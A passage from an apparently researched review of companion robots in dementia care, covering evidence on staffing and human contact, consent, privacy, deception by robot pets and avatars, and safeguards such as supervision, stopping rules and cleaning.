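That confidence seems excessive. Because the method scales up a small difference between prefectures, anything else that gave subsidizing prefectures 2.5% more care workers would explain the entire result. Eggleston and colleagues reduced this risk by controlling for local wages, unemployment, population and other subsidies for recruiting staff, but they could not rule it out. Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. Eggleston and colleagues report that adopting robots roughly doubled the number of care workers on flexible contracts, from an average of about 12. Converting their logarithmic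 estimate exactly gives nearly three times as many, an increase that bed sensors or lifting belts seem unlikely to cause.

All of the growth was among these "non-regular" workers, who are often part-time. The estimate for permanent care workers was a small fall, with a margin of error from about 27% fewer to 17% more. Homes may therefore have replaced some permanent staff with a larger number of people working shorter hours. The survey did not record hours, and Eggleston and colleagues say the effect on staff time per resident remains an open question. This matters for residents with dementia, who may find it harder to form a relationship with a series of part-time carers than with someone they see every day.

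The study says even less about companion robots in particular. Of the 857 homes, 26% had a robot of some kind:

| Type of robot | What it does | Homes that had one |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Alerts staff when someone falls, leaves the bed or needs help | 14.9% |
| Transfer | Helps staff lift and move residents | 7.7% |
| Mobility | Helps residents move, wash or use the toilet | 5.3% |
| Communication | Provides comfort and interaction | 2.8% |

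Only about 24 homes had a communication robot, and the staffing estimates combine all types of robot. A lifting robot reduces the strain on a carer's back, whereas a companion robot does something that a visitor or a carer with time to talk could do. Even if lifting robots help homes keep staff, companion robots might still give homes a reason to employ fewer. The survey also recorded whether a home had adopted a robot, but some of those robots may no longer have been in use.

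A later study of the same industry, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), followed homes between 2020 and 2022. It found that homes with more robots also had more staff, especially when the robots were for monitoring. Their brief for the Cato Institute reports that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with 3% more caregivers, or about 1.2 people per home. This is more believable than the earlier 28%, although the two figures measure slightly different things and the later one is only a correlation.

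Lee and colleagues also conclude that staff moved towards "human touch" tasks as robots took over other work. Their results make this uncertain, because robots also took on a larger share of communication tasks in the homes that adopted them. We cannot tell from that share whether staff talked to residents less, or talked as much as before while robots added more conversation.

The most direct report of reduced contact concerns monitoring robots, which are not companions. Eggleston and colleagues cite a government survey in which 32% of workers who had used them said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Some of those visits would only have woken a sleeping resident, but others might have led to a chat. Among the Swiss interviewees, one older person thought a camera could spare both nurse and patient from constant checks, while some professional carers worried that staff would use cameras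 to decide whether a resident was worth a visit.

### Use after the researchers leave

Hung and colleagues saw no sign that PARO was replacing human care while staff or researchers guided every session, but after the project ended, staff left residents with it unsupervised. The team warn that robots could become a passive substitute for people, but don't claim that this had already happened. We don't know how long residents spent alone with PARO or what they would have been doing without it. The robot displaced human contact if staff gave it to residents they used to sit with, but residents who would have been alone anyway lost no contact and may have gained some comfort. Still, the finding shows that supervision can disappear once the people running a project leave.

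Families face a similar choice. One relative in Moyle's Australian study said that the robot seal made visits easier because her mother concentrated on it instead of repeating herself. Easier visits might encourage a daughter to come more often, or they might let her leave sooner without feeling guilty, as Tim's remark to Turkle suggested. A Swiss carer remembered a time when she could not leave work while her own mother, who had dementia, was in a rage. She would have been glad to send a Pepper robot that spoke in her voice. The robot would not have replaced a visit that day, since she could not go, but a daughter who always had that option might visit less often.

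### Time with people before and after adoption

None of these studies timed how long residents spent with staff, relatives and each other on ordinary days both before a home adopted a companion robot and after its use had become routine, though several measured something close to this.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Wada and Shibata | Residents' ties to each other over a year | Time with staff and relatives |
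| Okabe and colleagues | Speaking time in arranged 20-minute conversations | Contact during the rest of the day |
| Murayama and Takase | Frequency of contact with others over four weeks | Length of contact, and longer use |
| Wright | Observations and interviews before, during and after the trials | How many minutes of contact residents gained or lost |
| Eggleston and colleagues | Number of staff employed | Hours worked and time spent with residents |
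| Hung and colleagues | Unsupervised use after a project | Whether staff spent less time with residents |

None of the randomized trials in Abbott's review measured the effects on staff and relatives. The evidence on those effects comes only from interviews and observations, and staff may be reluctant to say that they spend less time with residents. Some staff in the Australian interviews believed that PARO could stand in for family by giving residents a sense of being loved. They meant this as praise, but critics of companion robots fear this attitude.

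Trials with a facilitator cannot show what happens without one. The facilitator provides company, starts conversations, brings in quiet people and takes the robot away from anyone who dislikes it. A comparison group with the same facilitator and a different activity, such as the reading group in Moyle's 2013 pilot, can show what the robot adds while she is there, but not whether it would still help, or might do harm, once she has gone. Researchers also cannot observe whether staff would leave a resident alone with the robot, because the facilitator stays with the resident.

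Some designers want robots to work without staff. *How can robots facilitate physical, cognitive, and social engagement* (Preston, Shippy and colleagues, 2024) describes robot-led activities developed with an American nursing facility of about 150 beds, most of whose residents were military veterans. The nursing assistants were overworked, so the team wanted activities that residents could start and follow without staff. But in such facilities the assistants also lead exercises and ask residents how they are feeling and whether they want to join an event. A robot that took over these jobs would save staff time by removing some of the residents' daily conversations. The team tested its prototypes in group sessions that researchers helped to run, so the tests could not show whether residents would lose those conversations.

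A loss of human contact could be small enough for researchers to miss. Two half-hour group sessions a week, the schedule in Jøranson's Norwegian trial, give a resident an extra hour of company a week. If staff and visitors spent nine minutes less with her each day, she would lose all of that hour, but an observer who came only for the sessions would see her talking more than before. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to follow residents through whole days and separate conversation from washing, feeding and lifting. If homes received their robots on dates chosen at random, those still waiting could serve as the comparison group. The observations would also have to continue for months after the last facilitator had left, because that is when Hung and colleagues found residents alone with PARO.

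## Consent and deception when users have dementia

Many people with dementia can't give informed consent, which requires them to understand what someone is offering and remember it long enough to decide. Someone therefore needs to notice when a resident wants the robot taken away, which nobody can do if she is alone with it. Deception makes consent harder still. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, points out that people need true information to choose whether a robot should care for them. A woman who thinks PARO is a living seal may be delighted to hold it, but she has not knowingly agreed to hold a robot.

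### Signatures and spoken assent

Researchers combine several kinds of permission when participants have dementia. A relative or guardian gives proxy consent for someone who cannot legally consent. Assent and dissent are the person's own agreement and refusal, shown in words or behaviour, whatever their legal capacity. In Moyle and colleagues' large Australian trial of PARO, residents who were capable gave written consent, and next of kin gave it for the rest. Research assistants then obtained spoken assent at every session with PARO or the switched-off toy.

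The PARO group averaged 6.5 on a cognitive test scored out of 30, so relatives probably signed the consent forms for most of its residents. Families signed without knowing which group the home would join, so the only agreement to the particular object offered was the resident's own answer on the day.

It is hard to tell how often residents used this chance to refuse. Moyle and colleagues had consent for 459 people. Before the sessions began, 32 of them refused or were unavailable, but the researchers count those two reasons together. Residents also missed some sessions, but they may have been ill or on an outing rather than refusing.

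Spoken assent has limits with this group. A resident who has lost her speech can't give it, and one who is used to doing what staff ask may say yes to any polite visitor. Agreeing to hold a seal is also different from agreeing to be filmed. The assistants recorded residents with a small handheld camera, including those in usual care, who had no seal to accept or refuse. For residents who did not understand what the camera was for, permission to film depended on the relative's signature.

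Hung and colleagues object that research ethics committees tend to treat consent as a single formal event, often with a form in English. They recommend process consent, in which researchers check consent again at each encounter. The researcher and a staff member who knows the resident watch how the resident responds to the robot. They take reaching for it or laughing as a sign that the resident wants to go on, and withdrawing or turning away as a sign of discomfort or lack of interest.

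Watching residents' gestures for assent can reveal a change of mind that a signature would miss, such as when a resident enjoys the robot on Monday and is frightened of it on Wednesday. But gestures are ambiguous. A resident may turn away because her back hurts, or sit still because she can't move. Stillness is especially hard to interpret with Lovot because the robot rolls up to people, and many participants in the Canadian project used wheelchairs and may not have been able to leave. If researchers treat the absence of protest as assent, they will overestimate the willingness of the residents least able to protest.

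### A man with advanced dementia and no proxy

Hung and colleagues illustrate the hardest case with Mr Lee, an older resident with advanced dementia who can't sign a consent form and has no relative or close friend to act as his proxy. Ordinary research rules would exclude him. That protects him from researchers who might take advantage of his inability to object in words, but it also denies him a robot that might comfort him when he is already at risk of isolation. If researchers exclude everyone like him, they also can't find out whether the robot helps such people.

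A care aide noticed that a resident smiled and leaned forward when he saw others with the robot, and remembered that he enjoyed touching things, so the aide argued for letting him take part. During the sessions, the aide and the researcher watched for signs that he wanted to stop.

There is a good case for including him in the study, but these observations aren't enough to decide it. A smile across the room suggests that he would like to be near the robot, but not that he would let researchers record his behaviour and publish what they learn. Nor can we tell from his gestures who has the legal authority to enrol him. The aide knows him well but may want a popular project to succeed, so someone unconnected with the research should have to agree as well.

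If he is excluded, he loses whatever help the robot would have given him. The researchers are still trying to find out how much that is, and trials so far suggest a modest benefit at best. The risk is also small, because sessions last no more than half an hour and anyone present can end them at once. Including him seems easier to justify than excluding him, provided that an independent person agrees, the researchers promise to stop at the first sign of distress, and they record no more than the study needs.

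Staff could also let him spend time with the robot without collecting any data about him. He would get whatever benefit it offers, although researchers would learn nothing about people in his position. But once the robot is part of daily care, no research ethics committee checks how staff get his agreement.

### Refusal in daily care

A university ethics committee approved both Canadian projects, but only as research. After the PARO project ended, the decision to leave the robot with residents was the home's. Committees are also unlikely to review products sold directly to consumers, according to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines the company documents behind ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot for older people who live alone. Government agencies reviewed ElliQ before hosting pilots of it, but there is no such review when someone buys one online.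 Two of the paper's authors work for Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ.

In *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* (2017), the philosopher Anders Nordgren advises carers to accept a refusal unless they have a strong reason to press. Carers sometimes have such a reason when a person refuses to eat, wash or take medicine, because these are essential for survival, health or hygiene. A companion robot is at most a useful extra, so carers have less justification for pressing someone to use it.

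Nordgren lists eight ways to respond when someone refuses a robot, from clearer information to deception and coercion. If the robot seems to be in the person's best interest, he would let carers explain it more simply, rephrase the question, give reasons, or present the choice more attractively. They might also offer a reward or appeal to a doctor's authority. He rules out deception and coercion because human carers could give more help instead.

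Some of the milder methods deserve more suspicion than Nordgren gives them. One of his examples of rephrasing is "This is fine, isn't it?", which he treats as a refined way to obtain informed consent. But the question invites a yes, and when a resident agrees with whatever people suggest, that yes reveals little about what they think of the robot. Nordgren also thought that deception would not work yet, because robots did not look or behave enough like humans. But a robot pet only has to pass for an animal, and *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* reports that some users with dementia believed the Joy for All cats and dogs were real.

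People can also record their wishes in an advance directive before they lose the capacity to decide. Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, interviewed 20 health professionals and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy. Most favoured such directives. Where there was none, they expected the proxy to decide as the patient would have wished. They also thought later distress should be able to cancel earlier consent. One interviewee worried that a patient might dislike a robot and the robot might fail to detect this.

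Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, reached similar conclusions from 25 publications on robots and other devices that coach older people. They recommend collecting consent regularly and reminding users each time what the technology does. These proposals are sensible, but few people will have thought to leave instructions about companion robots in advance.

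Even a clear yes may reflect a lack of alternatives. In his later paper *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow accepts that people's own choice can count in favour of robot care, but warns that designers decide which options people have. A resident who accepts a robot because no person is available has made a real choice, but from poor options.

### Devices that watch and listen

A resident's gestures can show that she likes a robot's company, but not that she agrees to be recorded, because she can't tell from seeing or touching the robot where the sound and pictures go.

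Privacy may matter little with simple robot pets. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) analyses interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Only two mentioned privacy, and both dismissed the concern because they believed that these robots do not store personal information. That reasoning would not apply to Lovot, which has cameras and microphones, or RoBoHoN, which sent users' speech to a remote server. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of US adults about talking robots. Of the 315 people who added written comments, 45 raised invasion of privacy, making it the most common subject.

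*Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults* (Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) describes a far more intrusive companion, a tablet that shows an animated dog or cat. It cost about $400 a month. Technicians in Latin America and the Philippines watch and listen through the tablet around the clock and type replies, which it speaks aloud. Even when the pet appears to be asleep, the device can switch on its sensors to check on the user.

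A staff member at an organization that used the pet-avatar explained how social workers there obtained consent. They gave the client, or a proxy if the client was too impaired, a short demonstration with some questions about music, then asked, "are you comfortable with this? Can we put this in your home?" They briefly mentioned that there was a person to talk to. They did not dwell on the constant watching because they thought it would make anxious clients more anxious.

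For disclosure, the developer relied on a sticker about audio and video streaming and on the avatar introducing itself as "powered by a team of professionals." He said this was vague partly on purpose, and that carers could decide how much to explain.

Staff may have meant to be kind, but they didn't tell clients that a stranger could see them, which is the fact most likely to make someone refuse. People undress, quarrel and discuss money in front of a pet in ways they would not in front of a stranger. The omission also affects a client who would soon have forgotten the explanation, because the stranger still sees her.

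Portacolone's account of the service comes from a public seminar in 2018, two interviews with staff and a selective reading of media coverage. It shows how one company and one of its customers handled disclosure at the time, but not how common such vague disclosure is.

One episode from those interviews shows a better way to check consent. A user complained that the avatar was "like a nagging wife", so the staff offered to remove it. He decided to keep it because he found it helpful. The offer gave him an easy way to tell the staff whether he wanted it gone, which they could not have learned from his complaint alone.

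Intuition Robotics makes stronger promises about ElliQ. Its code of ethics says the company will share data only with the user's specific permission and will make sure that the user "truly understands" the request. Berlinger and colleagues examined the company's documents, so their study can't show how many users do understand. The company also designed ElliQ for a different group from the residents with dementia who typically use PARO. Someone who can't retain an explanation needs protection that doesn't depend on her memory. Some professionals interviewed by Wangmo and colleagues in 2019 wanted devices to collect only the data that clinical care requires, which would protect her even if she forgot that the device was there.

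A resident's proxy also can't consent for everyone else in the room. Visitors, care staff and a neighbour in the next bed may speak within range of the microphone. Intuition Robotics wants ElliQ to notice when guests are present and avoid medical subjects. That would protect the user's medical privacy, but guests may still not know what the device picks up.

### Three kinds of deception

Portacolone and colleagues distinguish three ways the pet-avatar can deceive someone with cognitive impairment. The person may not know who is behind the device, may believe it has feelings, or may believe it is alive.

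The first kind occurs when nobody has told the user about the technicians, or when he has forgotten or never understood this. Portacolone and colleagues describe a *Wired* report about a widower with cognitive impairment who lived alone in the countryside and named his avatar Pony. He was a computer expert, yet reportedly nobody had told him that people were operating the avatar. His daughter felt uneasy about keeping this from him and wondered whether she was tricking him.

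The second kind of deception concerns feelings. Pony often told the man that it loved him or that he was its best friend. Once, when Pony said it loved him, he turned to his daughter and said, "She does! She thinks I'm real good!" He was pleased, but he believed he was hearing from a single devoted friend, when the words came from technicians working in shifts. Some of them may have been fond of him, which makes his belief harder to call simply false. If software had written the same words, there would have been no fondness behind them.

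The third kind is the belief that the device is a living creature. The man also stroked Pony's paws and cheeks on the screen. He may have thought the dog was alive, but people pat cars and talk to photographs without thinking they are alive.

PARO has no hidden operator, so only the second and third kinds of deception apply to it. BOCCO emo had human operators, but some of its users knew about them, so hiding operators is a choice. A company could end the first kind of deception for many users by telling them plainly that people operate the robot. Affectionate phrases cause much of the second kind, and a company could leave them out. The third kind can arise even if everyone has told the truth, because fur, movement and a cry are enough to suggest an animal.

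Someone using a talking robot may think a person is speaking when it is only software. Intuition Robotics promises that ElliQ will never pose as human and will remind users that it is a robot if they seem confused. But users who can't remember the reminder may need it many times a day, and we can't tell from the company's promise how they would react.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow argued against robot pets even before the 2006 paper that he wrote with Linda Sparrow. His argument in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) has five steps:

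1. Real pets are good for people partly because they are true companions, with experiences and affection of their own.
2. A robot feels nothing and only imitates emotion.
3. The most important benefits of a robot pet therefore depend on mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
4. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and indulging in this kind of sentimentality violates it.
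5. It is unethical to design and make robots that presuppose or encourage the delusion.

The third step does not cover every benefit. Sparrow accepts that a robot pet could give people something to talk about, and that warm, soft robots might one day relax people as stroking an animal does. Much of the evidence from care homes concerns conversation around the robot or brief calm while holding it. Because neither requires a false belief, his argument has little bearing on those benefits and applies more strongly to an owner's sense that the robot loves or needs her.

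The fourth step doesn't apply well to people with advanced dementia. Someone who has lost the ability to see the world accurately can't have a duty to do so, and it would be cruel to blame a resident for believing her robot cat is real. If anyone has done wrong, it must be the people who made the robot or gave it to her. Sparrow and Sparrow later put more weight on these people's responsibility. As Tamir summarizes their view, intending to deceive an old person is wrong even when the motive is kind.

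### Enjoyment without a false belief

One reply is that people can respond warmly to a robot without being wrong about it. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, compares people's feelings for robot pets with their feelings for fictional characters. If the comparison holds, such feelings need not be sentimental in Sparrow's sense. According to a Lancaster University summary, Mark Coeckelbergh made a related argument in 2010, likening bonds with robots to those that children form with teddy bears and adults with pets or favourite gadgets. Rodogno still worries that widespread use of artificial companions could lead people to lose valuable ways of life.

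This reply works for residents who can say that PARO is a machine and enjoy it anyway, but not for everyone. One care professional in Koh's Irish interviews described a resident who kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot cat. She could not walk safely on her own, and she became irritated when staff stopped her. A theatre audience may weep for a character without trying to intervene, but this resident tried to feed the cat, and she seems to have believed that it was hungry.

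Other people with advanced dementia may have no belief either way. Someone who strokes the robot's fur and smiles may never consider whether it is alive. If so, Sparrow's objection to delusion doesn't apply to her. But an observer can't easily tell from this behavior whether she is pretending, mistaken or just enjoying the fur.

### Benevolent deception

Other writers accept that some users are deceived but argue that this can be justified. Tamir describes the view that deception in a robot's design may be ethical if the intentions are good, the person benefits and nobody breaches their trust. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020) report the researcher Ipke Wachsmuth's argument that the illusion of a response to an old person's feelings and suffering could be enough.

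This defence is strongest for someone who can't remember being told that the cat is a machine. Telling her again gives her no lasting knowledge, and it may hurt her each time. But she is also least able to discover the deception, complain about it or judge whether the comfort is worth it. Other people have to make that judgement for her, and some of them benefit when she is quiet.

Tamir's proposal includes a principle of "minimally-necessary deception." Taken literally, this would require a carer who wants to comfort a resident to try a soft toy before PARO, because PARO had no clear advantage over the switched-off seal on mood in Moyle's trial. A toy may also deceive the resident, but it does not cry out or respond to her voice.

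### Going along with a resident's reality

Staff in the Irish homes mostly took a third approach, which was to talk about a robot cat as though it were alive when a resident believed it was. One staff member said they would ask, "is little kitten okay here in the basket", because that was the resident's reality and she was happy with it. Koh and colleagues compare this with doll therapy, in which carers let people with dementia treat a doll as a baby. Talking about the cat this way also helped staff converse with residents who had very limited speech. One such resident could answer questions about how the cat was feeling, though she might not answer any others.

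Going along with a resident's belief that the robot is alive avoids the cruelty of repeated correction, but it can cause trouble when she acts on that belief. The woman who went to get milk for her robot cat was at greater risk of falling. Another care professional feared that residents would become distressed if they noticed that the pet never ate or drank, and wanted staff to introduce it as a robot. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets* gives the same advice.

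Carers can take a middle course between constant correction and playing along with everything. They can introduce the cat as a robot, let a contented resident go on believing it is alive, and avoid inventing details such as when it last ate. If she asks whether it is real, they can gently tell her the truth. If the answer upsets her and she asks again ten minutes later, repeating it may do more harm than good, and the carer could address what is worrying her instead. A resident who often worries about feeding the cat may be better off without it. The Irish interviews can't show whether this approach would cause less distress than playing along, and only seven of the 22 interviewees had used a robot pet with residents.

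### Attitudes to deception

People's views depend heavily on who is answering and what kind of deception they have in mind.

| Study | People asked | What they had seen or used | Views on deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berridge and colleagues | 825 US adults, average age 64 | Pictures of two talking robots | 69% would be uncomfortable if a supporter let them believe that one was human |
| Bradwell and colleagues | 67 gallery visitors, average age 28 | Four robot pets that they could handle | 6% named deception as a concern without prompting |
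| Koh and colleagues | 22 care professionals and managers in Ireland | A video of robot pets; seven had used them with residents | Most supported going along with residents; few worried about distress |
| Wangmo and colleagues (2019) | 20 health professionals and researchers in three countries | Varying experience of assistive technology | Divided |

In a June 2020 survey, Berridge and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had dementia and that their main supporter let them believe an artificial companion was a real human. About 44% said they would be very uncomfortable, and another 26% somewhat uncomfortable. Discomfort was more common among people aged 65 and over (73%) than among younger people (64%). Women were less comfortable than men, and people who were confident with computers were more comfortable than others.

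In the same survey, about 69% of respondents said a talking companion would probably or definitely not make them feel less lonely if they were lonely. Among those aged 65 and over, the figure was 76%. Respondents saw the device only in pictures, so their answers were guesses and are not evidence about how well such companions work. But they suggest carers should not assume an older person would welcome one.

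The sample came from an online panel in which about 95% of people were white and three quarters had a degree. About a quarter reported memory problems, but they were as comfortable with the deception as the rest. Participants did not need a dementia diagnosis, and some said they could not predict how they would feel if they had dementia. Sixteen expected they would have no opinion or not care.

Bradwell and colleagues found much less concern among younger adults who had just handled PARO, two Joy for All pets and a robot dinosaur called Pleo. Sixty per cent reported no ethical concerns, and 58% would have bought a device for an older relative. Only four of the 67 mentioned deception on their own. But when the researchers listed it as a possible problem, the average concern rating was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 7, so some people had reservations they had not written down. Unequal access because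 of cost worried them more, at 4.72.

The two surveys are less contradictory than they look. Mistaking a toy cat for a real one is a smaller error than mistaking software for a person, and people can more easily accept deception on a grandmother's behalf than on their own. The younger group had also chosen to visit an exhibition about intimacy and technology.

Most care professionals put residents' wellbeing ahead of literal truth, but some object to the deception. In the 2019 interviews by Wangmo and colleagues, a self-described "unbelievably honest doctor" felt that using robots meant deceiving people. The doctor did not object to a stuffed toy, but thought staff presented PARO as something else. A few others saw a conflict with professional ethics or dignity. Another interviewee saw no ethical problem and said the main thing was for the person to feel comfortable, as long as robots did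 not replace people.

Opposition was stronger when the robot might imitate someone the resident knew. In their 2025 Swiss study, Wangmo and colleagues asked about giving Pepper a loved one's voice. One older participant replied, "That would deceive me, I don't want that." Professional carers feared that residents would stop trusting them. A robot with her son's voice might lead a resident to think that he had visited, or to doubt him when he did, whereas a false belief about a cat doesn't affect her family relationships.

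None of these four groups consisted of people living with dementia. Sparrow and Sparrow proposed that older people themselves should take part in deliberation about robots in aged care, as a test of whether using robots is ethical. People with early dementia could join these discussions and say what they would want later.

People with dementia may behave in ways that contradict their earlier wishes. Suppose a woman tells her daughter that she would hate to be fooled by a toy, and three years later she spends her happiest hours with a robot cat she thinks is real. Nordgren cites guidance from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, that neither past nor present wishes should automatically take priority. Carers should consider how strong the wishes are, how important the decision is and how much distress it causes. Taking the cat away would distress her now for the sake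 of a preference she no longer remembers. Her earlier wish still gives staff a good reason not to tell her that the cat is alive.

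## Safeguards developed in care settings

Therapists and researchers developed safeguards for companion robots largely through practice, drawing on dementia care and infection control. Most of these safeguards require someone to be in the room, such as a carer who watches a resident's gestures for consent. The table lists the common ones.

| Safeguard | What staff do | Harm they hope to prevent |
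|---|---|---|
| Facilitated session | Stay with the resident, put the robot within reach and guide the interaction | Displacement, confusion, injury |
| Limited session length | End the session after a set time, usually 5 to 40 minutes | Tiredness, robot time crowding out other activities |
| Selection | Ask about the resident's interests, health and experience of animals | Fear, embarrassment, severe distress |
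| Stopping | Take the robot away if the resident turns away, grimaces or shouts | Use against the resident's will |
| Sharing | Use one robot with several residents | Exclusive attachment, isolation |
| Family involvement | Show relatives the robot and explain its purpose | Mistrust, a poor choice of resident |
| Cleaning | Disinfect hands, surfaces and fur, and keep records | Infection |
| Ending plan | Decide in advance how to withdraw the robot and what will take its place | Removal distress |

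### Binding rules, advice and research protocols

Few laws deal with interactions between residents and companion robots. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has treated PARO as a Class II medical device since 2009, according to *PARO*, a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA. The FDA classed it as a biofeedback device, which helps people regulate their own bodily state. Medicare and private insurers reimburse therapy with PARO when a clinician prescribes it for diagnosed anxiety, pain, depression or agitation. A prescription at least gives someone a reason to set an aim and check progress. But Class II is only the middle of three risk categories, and the classification does not establish whether PARO helps people with dementia or how long a care home should leave it with a resident.

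Hospitals and care homes can impose stricter rules, but only on their own staff. RDaSH, a National Health Service trust in northern England, approved the fourth version of its PARO procedure in March 2022. Staff in its mental health services for older people must supervise PARO closely, clean it after use, lock it in a cupboard, and record which patients handled it.

Researchers follow protocols approved by an ethics committee. These protocols can require them to seek a resident's assent at every session and to stop if the resident objects, but the requirements apply only while the study lasts.

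Most of the remaining documents are advice. The Danish Council of Ethics (Det Etiske Råd) wrote *Sociale robotter* (2010) for politicians and others in the field, three years after PARO reached some Danish nursing homes. The Council supported PARO as a supplement to care but never as a replacement for human contact. It saw an obvious risk that homes with tight budgets would use such robots to reduce human care, even if nobody intended harm. At the time, the Danish state had set aside three billion kroner for labour-saving technology. The Council wanted ethics committees to review research on PARO, but thought nursing homes could introduce it as an ordinary activity without such approval.

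The British standard BS 8611 is also guidance. *Applying Ethical Canvas For HRI Applications* (2020) describes the 2016 edition as a taxonomy with instructions for ethical risk assessment and recommendations for design. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council published principles for robotics in 2011. One is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. A manufacturer can ignore either document without breaking the law, unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

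In the Canadian consultation *Designing user centered policy for social robotics* (2026), people affected by dementia wanted clear and consistent regulation, and thought governments and the healthcare sector should be mainly responsible for it.

### Supervision, training and session length

The Danish Council noted that residents with dementia in Danish trials rarely stayed interested in PARO unless staff helped them. It suggested that PARO might therefore be hard to use to save staff time. This gives residents little protection, because staff can leave a robot with a resident even if it doesn't hold her interest.

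*Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots* (Ware, Rigaud and colleagues, 2025) reports how 20 professionals in and around Paris described their work with robots. All of them thought a human should be present. One psychologist said her team never left a patient with dementia alone with a robot, because they usually offered it when the patient was distressed, and a distressed person wants someone there. Facilitators also dealt with faults. When the humanoid robot NAO was slow to answer, some residents feared they had broken it, so the facilitator might ask whether NAO was tired. Other residents worried that a robot had hurt itself.

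These are good reasons for the custom of supervision, but none of the randomized trials described earlier compared the same robot with and without a facilitator, so nobody has isolated the effect of supervision.

Robohub's *Service robots boost Danish welfare* describes a "social robot drivers license" that Denmark introduced for care personnel in 2010. The Danish Technological Institute in Odense also held an international certification workshop, where participants from Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden learned to use PARO and discussed the ethics of using it. A certificate is only evidence of attendance, so researchers would have to compare homes with and without trained staff to find out whether the training protects residents.

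The French professionals were dissatisfied with their training. Manufacturers' materials covered technical matters but not what a therapist should do during a session. The professionals wanted role-play, short videos and written guidance they could consult. An activity leader pointed out that while one person is being trained, someone else has to look after the residents. Trained staff also leave, so a home that trains its team only once may have nobody qualified two years later.

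The evidence for limiting sessions is weaker still. Researchers chose lengths that suited their studies, or divided an hour among residents sharing one robot. No trial described here randomized residents to short or long sessions. A ten-minute session may leave more of the day for other activities, but nobody has shown that it prevents dependency or that an hour causes it. Fixed schedules can also leave a resident without the robot when they are frightened, and the 2019 review by Hung and colleagues notes that research schedules did not always match residents' clinical needs.

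### Choosing residents and knowing when to stop

Staff usually begin with what they know about the resident. Hung's 2019 review recommends the simple precaution of asking whether a resident likes animals, because some residents responded to PARO with fear, anger or agitation, and researchers suspected that bad experiences with animals might explain some of these reactions. The review also found that researchers did not know whether good experiences with animals made people more likely to engage with the robot.

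Selecting by stage of dementia is harder to justify. The French professionals found that PARO reassured people with advanced dementia and considered it suitable for them. The trials described earlier had conflicting results on whether people with mild or severe dementia gain more, so a short supervised try-out seems a better basis for selection than a cognitive test score.

Whether a robot activity suits someone depends on the task as well as the diagnosis. One neuropsychologist in the French study invited only people who scored above 20 out of 30 on a cognitive test to a memory workshop with a robot, but was less strict about gentle gymnastics. INDUCT's *Social Health Domain 3*, guidance from a European dementia research network, advises against robot quizzes in the day centres it covers because they confront people with what they can no longer do. It favours relaxed activities that several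 people can join.

A French geriatrician was cautious about using robots with patients with psychotic disorders because taking the robot away could cause intense anxiety or crying, but gave no figures for how often this happens. In their description of the French project ROBETHICS, Dacunha, Ware and colleagues also list excessive attachment among the ethical problems that can discourage professionals from using robots. Choosing patients carefully can't do much about this risk in general, since a resident who takes to the robot at once may also miss it most.

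Professionals disagree about how much protest should end a session. One geriatrician in Ware's study treated even slight disagreement as a refusal, while an activity leader thought a session was worth pursuing "if they don't start screaming, crying, or trying to leave." The geriatrician's standard is safer for residents who can't speak, because many of them will never scream or be able to walk away. Staff can offer the robot again another day, since some people who refused at first later asked to join in. But the French professionals advised against insisting when someone refuses every time.

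No trial has tested a stopping rule. The case for one is mainly ethical, though Hung's review also includes reports that pressing uninterested people to take part could make them more agitated. Staff also need to know what is causing the distress. Some residents in Moyle's films were angry because the assistant had taken PARO away, so removing it at the first sign of distress could upset them more. When the cause is unclear, a facilitator can move the robot just out of reach and see whether the resident relaxes or reaches for it.

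### Sharing, relatives and cleaning

Sharing a robot gives residents something to talk about and probably makes it harder for any one of them to spend all day with it. Nobody has tested whether this prevents dependency. Staff in an Australian study covered by Hung's review thought PARO helped more in individual sessions than in groups, so a home that shares its robot to protect residents may be giving them less comfort than it could.

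Relatives can tell staff about a resident's lifelong fear of dogs, or notice that a resident has changed. Before introducing its robot, one French nursing home held a meeting to show it to families and explain why staff would use it. A psychologist thought this secured a form of family approval, even where the law did not require it, and spared visitors the shock of unexpectedly finding a parent with a robotic seal. The practice is sensible, but there is no evidence on whether such meetings reduce distress or keep relatives visiting.

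The Danish Council recommended that a forum including representatives of the people receiving care decide whether to introduce a robot at all. None of the 20 professionals in Ware's study reported helping to choose the robot they used, and one psychologist said it had "invited itself" into the residence. Residents are unlikely to have had much say if staff had none.

Cleaning is the safeguard that researchers have tested most directly. PARO's fur is hard to keep clean, and staff cannot routinely remove it for machine washing. Digital Health's *PARO the robotic seal one step closer to being introduced* (2018) reports on nine months of hygiene tests by Kathy Martyn of the University of Brighton. According to Hung's review, PARO stayed within the benchmark for cleanliness when hospital staff followed an infection-control protocol. However, staff found the cleaning long and onerous, and the researchers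 warned that this could limit PARO's use. The test measured how clean the robot was, not whether fewer patients became ill.

Under the RDaSH procedure, staff and patients clean their hands before touching PARO, and staff wipe any surface before placing the robot on it. Patients with an infection or open wounds must not handle it. If blood or other bodily fluids get on the fur, the trust has to send PARO back to the manufacturer for a new skin.

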